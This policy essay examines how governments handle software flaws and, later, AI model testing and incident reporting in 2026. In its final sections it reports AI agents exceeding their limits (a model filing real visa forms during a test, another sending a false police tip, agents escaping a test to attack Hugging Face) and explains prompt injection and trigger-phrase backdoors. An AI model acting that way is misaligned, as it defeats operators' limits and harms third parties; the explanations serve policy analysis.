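Officials have mostly explained why they keep particular flaws secret. In its 2015 statement, the NSA said it could lose intelligence by disclosing a flaw. That doesn't explain why the total number of flaws it keeps has to be secret, since a total doesn't identify any product.

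A better argument would be that rivals could learn from changes in the total. If the number fell sharply after a round of Windows patches, a foreign intelligence service could guess that the NSA had been exploiting some of the patched flaws. Totals could also mislead the public. A count of 300 flaws, for example, might alarm people who didn't know that 250 of them were in Russian missile systems.

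Both problems seem manageable. The government could publish the number a year late and count widely used commercial products separately from everything else. It has already published the 39 disclosures, and it is hard to see what a rival learned from them. Officials have also released figures that make them look good, such as the 91%, and Michael Daniel denied that the government had "vast stockpiles". That makes it harder to argue that such numbers are too sensitive to publish. Schwartz and Knake argued in their Belfer Center paper that official information about the process, combined with clear oversight, would increase public confidence in it.

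Outsiders would probably learn the most about the stockpile from the number of flaws that agencies exclude from review. If agencies exclude only five a year, the official figures cover nearly everything the government acquires, and Healey's estimate of dozens looks about right. If they exclude 100 a year, the 91%, the 39 disclosures and the leaked two out of 100 cover only part of what it acquires, and the stockpile could be in the hundreds. A count of all the flaws held on a given day would answer the question more directly, but the law doesn't require anyone to produce one. The law already requires the director to give the excluded number to the intelligence committees every year, so publishing it would take almost no extra work.

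## Does giving one agency both defence and attack bias its decisions?

Giving one agency both jobs probably biases its decisions, but nobody outside government can say by how much. An agency that spies through software flaws and also advises people on fixing them has an obvious reason to keep those flaws secret. The NSA appears to have put spying first at least once, when it promoted a random-number standard that it could probably break. It has also disclosed flaws it could have used for spying, including a serious one in Windows in January 2020.

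### Who gains and who is harmed

Critics argue that an agency that keeps a flaw secret gets the benefit, while most of the harm falls on people it does not answer to. If the NSA keeps the file-sharing flaw secret, its director can show the president what the agency learned. A hospital that criminals attack through the same flaw pays for the damage, and its staff will probably never find out that the government could have prevented it. Even honest officials can see the gains more clearly than the losses. They are biased in this sense if they withhold flaws that an impartial judge with the same information would disclose.

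In December 2013 the President's Review Group argued that keeping the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, in an agency that also attacks systems could bias decisions against defence. The panel thought staff who had found a way into a system "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". It also noted that senior managers see the intelligence from a successful break-in, while steady defensive work offers fewer dramatic successes. Outside experts told the panel they did not trust the NSA's commitment to defence, which is a practical problem because private companies own most of the systems that need defending.

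The panel also explained why shared technology makes the conflict worse. Commanders can secretly order their own people to fix a weakness while still exploiting it in the enemy's systems, but civilian systems have many owners who don't take orders from the military. The government usually cannot tell all of them how to protect themselves without also telling its adversaries.

### What attackers know about defence

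NSA officials have long replied that the two jobs help each other. One said in a speech that the missions "complement each other" and make the agency better at detecting and preventing threats. The argument has some merit. MeriTalk's *The Situation Report* lists "red teaming" as part of the defensive mission itself. In red teaming, staff hack the government's own systems to find flaws before an adversary does. The Review Group agreed that experts learn from both breaking into systems and protecting them, and it wanted the two sides to keep collaborating after a split.

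Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive part of Britain's GCHQ, made a different and better argument in 2018. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them.

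A rule can give an outside defender that access, as the VEP does for Homeland Security, but it works only if the intelligence agencies follow it. American agencies largely ignored the 2010 version, and the current charter still lets them withhold some flaws from the rest of the board. Levy worked for GCHQ and had an interest in keeping the NCSC inside it, but the American record gives his argument some support.

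Neither argument shows that the decisions are impartial. People who attack systems may understand better than anyone how dangerous a flaw is and still want to keep it secret, as the NSA did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

### A random-number standard with a hidden weakness

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four methods for generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which NIST must consult by law.

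The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but working out which number someone used is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number, s, and at each step it does two things:

- It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, leaving off the first 16 bits.
- It replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

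An outsider who sees the output learns almost all of sQ but cannot work out s. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they need only about 32 bytes of output to predict the rest. They can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover sQ, then multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives them the generator's next secret number and so all its later output.

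Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They accused nobody, because they could not tell whether anyone knew d. NIST kept the method in its standard anyway. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had put a back door in it. NIST advised people to stop using the method that month and dropped it from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014.

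The NSA has never admitted that it knew d. Its director of research wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the method once researchers found the possible back door. In FCW (2016), Curtis Dukes, who ran the defensive directorate, declined to discuss whether the agency had helped to weaken the standard. He said the NSA "does not intentionally weaken cryptographic standards" and that his own staff depended heavily on commercial standards.

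If the usual account is right, the NSA might have defended the back door as "nobody but us", since only someone who knew d could use it. Juniper's firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q, show how that protection can fail. In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that Q with their own. Changing that one number probably gave them a back door that only they could use, so they did not need the original secret. Juniper did not announce the problem until December 2015.

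This is the strongest public evidence that combining the missions can harm defence. NIST listened to the NSA because of its expertise in protecting information, and the NSA apparently used that trust to help its spies. But the NSA apparently planted this weakness, whereas the VEP covers flaws that agencies find, so the case is little evidence of how officials choose between disclosing and keeping such flaws. The Review Group addressed planted weaknesses separately, recommending that the government support encryption standards and not "in any way subvert" commercial software.

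### The Windows flaw of January 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a Windows 10 flaw that the NSA had found and reported. For the first time, the agency let Microsoft credit it publicly. The flaw was in how Windows checked digital certificates, which vouch for the identity of a website or a program's author. Windows compared a certificate's public key with one it trusted but did not check that both used the same curve settings. An attacker could choose settings that let them make a certificate with the trusted public key and a private key they knew. They could then pass off a malicious program as genuine Microsoft software.

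A spy agency could have made extensive use of that flaw, so the NSA gave up something of value by disclosing it. In April 2021 Microsoft also credited the NSA with finding serious flaws in Exchange, its email server. These cases are evidence against the idea that the agency keeps every flaw it can use.

The NSA's disclosure of the Windows 10 certificate flaw in 2020 is weak evidence that the agency weighs the public's interests fairly. The Department of Defense had moved huge numbers of its computers to Windows 10, so the flaw threatened networks that the NSA has to defend. An agency that cared only about those networks might have made the same choice. But the flaw used by EternalBlue also threatened the department's networks, and the NSA kept that one secret anyway. Perhaps WannaCry had made officials more cautious by 2020, or perhaps the certificate flaw was less useful to them. It is not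 publicly known how long the agency had known about the certificate flaw, or whether anyone there argued for keeping it.

A decision about a flaw that was valuable to spies and dangerous mainly to civilians would be a much better test of bias. If the NSA has disclosed such a flaw, it has not explained its decision in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

### Advice to split, followed by a merger

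The Review Group wanted the NSA to do little besides foreign intelligence. It recommended making the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate a separate agency within the Department of Defense, reporting to the department's cyber policy office instead of through intelligence channels. The panel would have preferred to use the directorate to build up Homeland Security's cyber defences, but it expected Congress to resist moving the work out of the defence budget. Under the recommendation, the Secretary of Defense would therefore still have been in charge of both defence and attack.

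In February 2016 the NSA's director, Mike Rogers, announced a reorganisation called NSA21 that merged the agency's defensive directorate with its signals intelligence directorate. Lyngaas (2016) reports that Rogers wanted the two to work more closely, although the defensive directorate's job included finding software flaws and the signals intelligence directorate's included exploiting them. Dukes told reporters that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. In *The NSA Must Adapt to Survive the Digital Age*, Shedd (2016), a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called Rogers's decision to overhaul the agency admirable.

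Critics of the NSA's reorganisation thought defence would suffer. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) quotes Snowden's remark that an agency treating defence as an afterthought is "a National Spying Agency". The blog post also objects that only the intelligence committees would review such a lasting change, mostly in secret.

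The agency partly reversed the merger in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. This gave defence its own leader and public face again, but within the same agency and under the same director. The Windows disclosure came three months later, but the NSA had already been reporting flaws for years without public credit, so the change may have been mostly in publicity.

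If the NSA's structure made a large difference, the share of flaws it disclosed should have fallen after the 2016 reorganisation and risen after the one in 2019, but the government has published too few figures for outsiders to check. The NSA has remained the VEP's secretariat throughout these reorganisations.

### Britain puts a defender in the chair

GCHQ published its own Equities Process on 29 November 2018. Like the American charter, it favours disclosure by default, and officials need a "clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep a flaw secret. According to Tech Monitor, they consider how much they rely on the flaw for intelligence, how likely someone else is to find and exploit it, and who would be exposed. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that they review decisions within twelve months.

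The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes who decides. It comes from IPCO, the office of the judge who oversees how British agencies use their surveillance powers. Experts from across the intelligence agencies sit on a technical panel. Above it, an Equity Board brings in other departments "as required", and its chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the oversight committee at the top, which can consider cases the board passes up.

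A defender therefore chairs both senior levels, which the American process does not guarantee. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its chief executive works for an organisation that wants to use the flaws. The American board also has permanent members from departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the British decision-makers seem to come almost entirely from the intelligence community, and it wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations. Its members make the products that need patching, so they would benefit from hearing about flaws sooner.

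Britain's advantage is that an outside commissioner inspects the decisions. GCHQ's director asked for this oversight, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, and it became a legal duty on 8 December 2022. The UK government (2022) said the commissioner's powers include audit, inspection and investigation.

After two visits in 2019, inspectors from IPCO reported that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. They were less sure that it was adding up the risks of all the flaws it kept secret. This criticism matters because decisions that are reasonable individually can create a serious risk together. If a flaw has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year, keeping it secret may look safe. But if GCHQ kept 50 such flaws and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one being rediscovered within a year would be about 95%. The inspectors also wanted better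 oversight by ministers, and they expected GCHQ to start sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report on the process.

By January 2022, IPCO's inspectors were satisfied that the process was "working effectively" and that staff were recording reasons and evidence in enough detail, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*. But they were still asking how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, made sure it considered flaws that other public bodies found or bought. Otherwise, a police force that buys a phone-hacking tool might escape review, as the FBI did with the San Bernardino iPhone.

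A lack of money may limit the inspections. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO lists the Equities Process among the duties it has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and it warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

These inspections are the best public evidence that an agency with both missions can decide carefully, because the inspectors saw classified records. They do not rule out bias, because an official can write a well-reasoned case for secrecy that still gives too little weight to the interests of people outside the agency. The published findings also omit the number of flaws GCHQ kept secret.

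### China's 48-hour rule

The American and British processes cover flaws that the government finds or buys. China also collects reports of flaws from the companies that make the products. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also limits researchers' freedom to publish details before a patch exists and bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

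Makers must also fix the flaws, so the rule has a defensive purpose. But it gives the government details of many flaws before users have a patch. Researchers at the Atlantic Council concluded in 2023 that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service and runs hacking operations abroad.

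Even before the rule, there was evidence that the security ministry, which runs one of China's national vulnerability databases, held back some dangerous flaws. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database usually published flaws faster than its American equivalent but took much longer over some of the most dangerous ones, including flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The company later reported that somebody had backdated the entries for 267 of the flaws it had singled out, probably to hide the delays.

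The evidence that the ministry exploits reports made under the 2021 rule is more circumstantial. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, probably as a result of the rule. The timing fits, but zero-day use was also rising elsewhere, and Microsoft did not publicly trace any particular report to an attack. Mosk's Glasswing study found no evidence that Chinese disclosure changed after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, but it measured what companies published, not what the state did with their reports beforehand.

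The industry ministry that receives the reports is not a spy agency, but keeping defence and attack in separate organisations does little good if the defenders have to pass on what they learn.

### Europe's new reporting duty

The European Union now also requires makers to report flaws to the state, though in fewer cases. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of most connected hardware and software sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that malicious attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available.

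The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that ENISA runs. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. This can help defenders a great deal. If attackers are breaking into water companies in Spain, Polish officials can warn water companies in Poland before a patch exists.

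It also means officials in many countries may learn about an unpatched flaw that somebody has already shown can be exploited. In October 2023 about 50 security experts, including some from Google and EFF, warned EU lawmakers in an open letter that governments could use the reports for spying or surveillance. They added that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves and that early reporting might discourage researchers from working with makers. They asked the EU either to drop the requirement or to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attack and start the reporting period only once a fix was available.

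Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not adopt the ban. But they let national teams delay passing on a report for cybersecurity reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only general information. These limits mean fewer people know about a flaw, but they do not stop the first government to receive the report from exploiting it. The danger varies by country. Sweden, for example, moved its national cybersecurity centre into its signals intelligence agency in 2024.

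The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it applies only when attackers already know about the flaw. An intelligence service would usually have only a short time to use it before the patch came out. The duty is less than a month old, so evidence of misuse has had little time to appear.

### What evidence of bias would look like

Suppose an agency reviews 100 flaws and keeps nine secret, when an impartial judge would have kept three. The bias consists of the other six, which outsiders cannot see. The public learns about flaws that the agency announces, such as the Windows flaw, which make it look generous, and about those that someone leaks or steals, such as EternalBlue and Dual_EC_DRBG, which make it look reckless. These cases show that the NSA has both disclosed flaws and kept them secret, but counting them would not reveal how often it does either.

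A blind test would reveal more about bias. Reviewers with security clearances and no part in spying could decide a sample of closed cases again without knowing the original outcomes. If they would have disclosed most of the flaws that the agency kept, the charge of bias would look strong. An inspector general or IPCO could run such a test without publishing any flaw, though no government has said it has tried one. Even a large difference between the reviewers' decisions and the agency's would not prove that a separate defensive agency would do better, because Levy could still be right that the spies would show it fewer flaws.

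## Which government bodies now learn about AI models' flaws and capabilities?

In the United States, the NSA leads the assessment of how well AI models can hack. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models are capable enough for the government to examine before release. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the White House keeps the terms secret. Since October, the director of national intelligence has also led work on how companies should report AI accidents to the federal government. Civilian bodies in California and the European Union can demand some information by law, and civilian testers in the United States and Britain get it through agreements with developers.

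These bodies learn about different things. An AI model can find a flaw in somebody else's software, such as the missing length check in the file-sharing program. A model can also have a vulnerability of its own, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past its safeguards. A dangerous capability need not involve any flaw, since a model that writes working exploits on request may be doing what its developer trained it to do. In an AI incident, something has already gone wrong, such as a model breaking into a real company during a test.

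### What the June order asks for

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, 60 days to set up a system for examining new models. They had to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for submitting models before release. The tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", so they would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

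The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director at the White House and others. The order leaves the threshold to be set in the classified process. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

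The government can therefore get a model more than 30 days before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no deadline and no test for what is appropriate. The order sets no default for or against sharing, unlike the VEP charter, which favours disclosure. A developer who heard nothing could not sue, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

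The assessments are also narrow, because they concern only a model's hacking ability. If NSA testers found a way past the model's safeguards while measuring that ability, the order would not require them to tell the developer. They might well do so anyway, and the framework may require it, but outsiders cannot read the framework. The order also sets no limits of its own on what agencies may do with a model they have received, leaving that to the framework.

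The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review gives agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. It warns that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that a federal collection of sensitive details about models could attract attackers, which is a realistic worry after the NSA and CIA leaks.

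### A secret framework

The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September the White House still had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive".

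Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to release the details. It also cites a Politico report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models. If so, the NSA would not examine cheaper or Chinese models through these reviews.

The secrecy quickly drew objections. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that federal agencies faced a lawsuit and that Protect Democracy, another advocacy group, had criticised the testing framework.

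De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects that officials have published no criteria. She notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. This seems a workable compromise, since developers would learn whether a model requires review without learning how to pass the test.

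Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy on other grounds. He thinks the government has little worth hiding yet, because private companies hold most knowledge of AI safety. In his view, the real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help it with both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a coherent reason for secrecy, but it describes a programme that largely benefits the agencies. It is less reassuring for anyone who expected the reviews to make models safer for the public.

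### How Gold Eagle passes on software flaws

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July under the same order, handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. It serves as a front end to a much older system. Since 2020, CERT/CC, the disclosure group at Carnegie Mellon University, has run an online platform called VINCE, where the people who find a flaw, the software's makers and coordinators discuss it until there is a patch. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme.

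Suppose an AI tool finds the missing length check in the file-sharing program, and ten people also report the mistake that week. According to ExecutiveGov, which relayed an announcement by CISA in August, Gold Eagle collects the reports, checks them and removes duplicates. If the flaw meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE. The program's maker then handles one case instead of eleven reports, and writes a patch as usual.

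CISA said its disclosure programme would follow established standards, so CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline would presumably apply. But reports must first go through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which sends only "select" reports to VINCE, according to the National Law Review. When that article was written, the administration had not explained how officials set priorities, how companies could take part, or what confidentiality rules applied. Without such rules, someone who reports a flaw cannot tell who will read the report before the maker does.

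It is unclear how much the NSA sees. The order requires the Treasury to form the clearinghouse "in consultation with" a list of officials, which could make the NSA either a joint founder or only an adviser. In August, CISA described a joint effort with the Treasury in which the NSA had no stated role in handling reports. But the White House lists the Department of War, which includes the NSA, among the departments running it. If NSA staff can see reports as they arrive, the agency will learn about many flaws before the makers do. If they only helped design the system, Gold Eagle gives them little new information.

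The defence establishment is also linked to the process through CERT/CC, which belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Department of War. The National Law Review describes this as partly a safeguard, because such centres must act objectively and avoid conflicts of interest, which is why companies trust them with sensitive data. It also raises the question of how the Treasury will direct work at a centre that the military sponsors. Since CERT/CC shares some information with its sponsors before publication, military officials could have heard about some flaws early even without Gold Eagle.

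The White House promised that Gold Eagle would bring patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts mostly thought such promises overblown, although they said the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. The clearinghouse may also be short of money, since the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for the coming fiscal year.

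Companies also need legal protection before they share what they know. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. In the summer, the law was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. By November, the expiry date was in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

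### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The NSA also appears to use the kind of model it assesses. The evidence about how the government has used Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, varies in quality.

*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 24 June that tests of Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems, and presented the finding as confirmed by the government. Finding weaknesses in one's own systems is defensive. But if Mythos found a flaw in a commercial product that those systems run, the charter would require the agency to submit it to the Equities Review Board unless an exception applied.

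The claim that the NSA uses Mythos for attacks has weaker support. On 5 June, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed another outlet's report that the agency was doing so, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside it. This is a second-hand press account, not an official announcement, and the executive order does not mention any such use. If the account is right, the agency that decides which models have dangerous hacking capabilities has been using one of them for attacks, with help from the developer's staff.

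A presidential memorandum signed the same day, NSPM-11, makes the report more plausible but does not confirm it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also directs the NSA and others to help companies secure their models and data centres, which could include joint testing and information sharing. The NSA therefore has official reasons to use, protect and evaluate these models.

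Anthropic also had conflicts with the government. Ferreira notes that the company had been called a supply-chain risk a few months before. Then in June the government used an export control order to cut off access to Anthropic's most capable AI. Such orders normally limit what companies may send abroad, and the Commerce Department usually administers them. Accounts differ on how many models the order covered. De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of the company's "frontier models", while the Congressional Research Service describes the suspension of a single model that had shown advanced hacking abilities.

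The nineteen-day shutdown bears on how voluntary the framework is. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement for new models, but the government had another legal power it could use to take a model off the market. De Mooy suspects that AI companies cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. She also mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. None of this proves that officials threatened anyone into joining the framework, but a company deciding whether to submit its next model would surely remember the shutdown.

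### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, and his office produces the yearly count of flaws disclosed through the VEP.

The force includes officials from outside the intelligence agencies. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists among its leaders the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump said the group would also consult the public, including consumers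 and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

According to Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, the force's charter requires it to review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers. The force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

Within days, Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested on a practice copy of a government form had instead found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

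The force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" such incidents, but no statute backed that demand. Tam's *United States* describes several bills from both parties that would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November. Companies had signed a White House accord in September that Trump called "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the force told Michael to design how AI companies report incidents. Michael is an under secretary in the Department of War, which includes the NSA. On 17 October Clayton said the force was considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said developers were responsible if their products hacked a website.

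The day before, three agencies had published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a civilian centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with the NSA and CISA. The NSA took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026).

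The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby defeats limits its operator set. An agent that leaves its practice network and logs in to a stranger's server has caused a control incident even if it does no harm there. If a firewall stops it at the last moment, the event is a near miss. The guidance sets up channels for reporting both to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an outsider manipulating the model, which rules out most jailbreaks, though Hoefer says the force is looking at those too.

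Prompt reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A duty to disclose "immediately" would not have shortened the time before detection, which made up most of the delay.

A company that does notice may still hesitate to report. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew could help a prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, so the people organising prosecutions are in regular touch with the people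 asking for reports.

CNA reports that on 12 November the force discussed part of this problem, namely how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers' reports, but CNA's account of the administration's statement does not include a finished standard.

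### The civilian recipients

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of NIST, is the main civilian tester of AI models in the US government. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration changed its terminology. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In the classified tests under the June order, the NSA's director makes the decisions and NIST's director has an advisory role.

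The centre has a larger role in incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the institute's standard advice on the subject and set up a community where organisations can share lessons. More than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society had joined the workshop that informed those plans. This approach is much more open than the NSA's, but it covers general lessons, and NIST cannot make a company hand over the details of a failure.

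Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, and it publishes some of what it finds. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering the model's biological and hacking abilities and how well its safeguards held up. Governments can evidently publish such results without showing attackers what to do. But the institute also works with defence and security agencies, and it chooses what to release.

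The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, that office must publish a yearly summary of the reports with the names removed. New York's law takes effect the same month.

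Both systems faced a test last summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. In California, officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. Much of the state's legal definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the agents had hurt nobody.

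GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, adds that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved, including those the agents had attacked. Legal reporting duties did not lead to these disclosures.

California may tighten its rules. On 18 November, a panel of experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended reports within 48 hours and a wider range of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also proposed letting state officials, instead of developers, choose which auditor evaluates a model. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

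### Who would hear about a particular discovery

The table applies these arrangements to four imaginary discoveries.

| Discovery | US federal agencies | California and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool finds the flaw in the file-sharing program | Gold Eagle, if the finder reports it there | EU cybersecurity teams, once the maker learns that attackers are exploiting it |
| A new model can write exploits for well-defended systems | The NSA and its partners, if the developer submits the model | California, through regular summaries of the risks of models that developers use internally; the AI Office, which can demand documents once the model is on the EU market |
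| Someone finds a jailbreak that removes a model's safeguards | Whichever agency the developer chooses to tell | Either, if the jailbreak leads to harm serious enough to report |
| An agent escapes from a test and enters a company's network | NIST, the NSA and CISA, if the developer reports it | The AI Office, if the incident is serious; California, if it meets the state's threshold |

Most of the federal bodies listed here depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. In nearly every case, the developer learns about its own models first and can decide how much the government learns. But if an NSA tester found a jailbreak while examining a submitted model, the agency would then know something about the model that its developer did not.

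## Would an AI incident body run by a security agency withhold what it knows?

An AI incident body collects reports of AI failures, misuse and near misses, works out what went wrong, and tells people who can act on it. If a spy agency staffed and directed the body, it would probably withhold some of what it learned. The agency would be most tempted to conceal weaknesses in models that foreign governments use, and least tempted to conceal an ordinary jailbreak of an American chatbot. Any answer has to rest mostly on the agency's incentives, because no body of this kind has a long record.

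### What the host could learn

A spy agency has little need to jailbreak an American model for its own use. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give the government's civilian testers models with reduced safeguards, and an intelligence agency could presumably negotiate the same. A trick that gets past safeguards is more useful against someone else's system. Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI model to summarise its email. The agency could send the ministry a message with hidden instructions that make the model forward other messages to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and it would work much like a flaw in the ministry's email program.

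If the host keeps the trick secret, every company with a similar assistant stays exposed to it. There seems to be no equivalent of the RAND study for such tricks, so nobody can say how soon others would find one. But anyone with an account can keep trying prompts, so simple tricks probably don't stay secret for long.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Someone who slips examples into a model's training data may be able to make it misbehave only when it receives a particular signal. A coding model might write sound programs until a request contains a certain five-word phrase, then insert a back door. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that it is difficult to test every input a model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would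 need about ten billion years. Researchers might find the behaviour in other ways, such as checking the training data, but they are unlikely to find it by chance.

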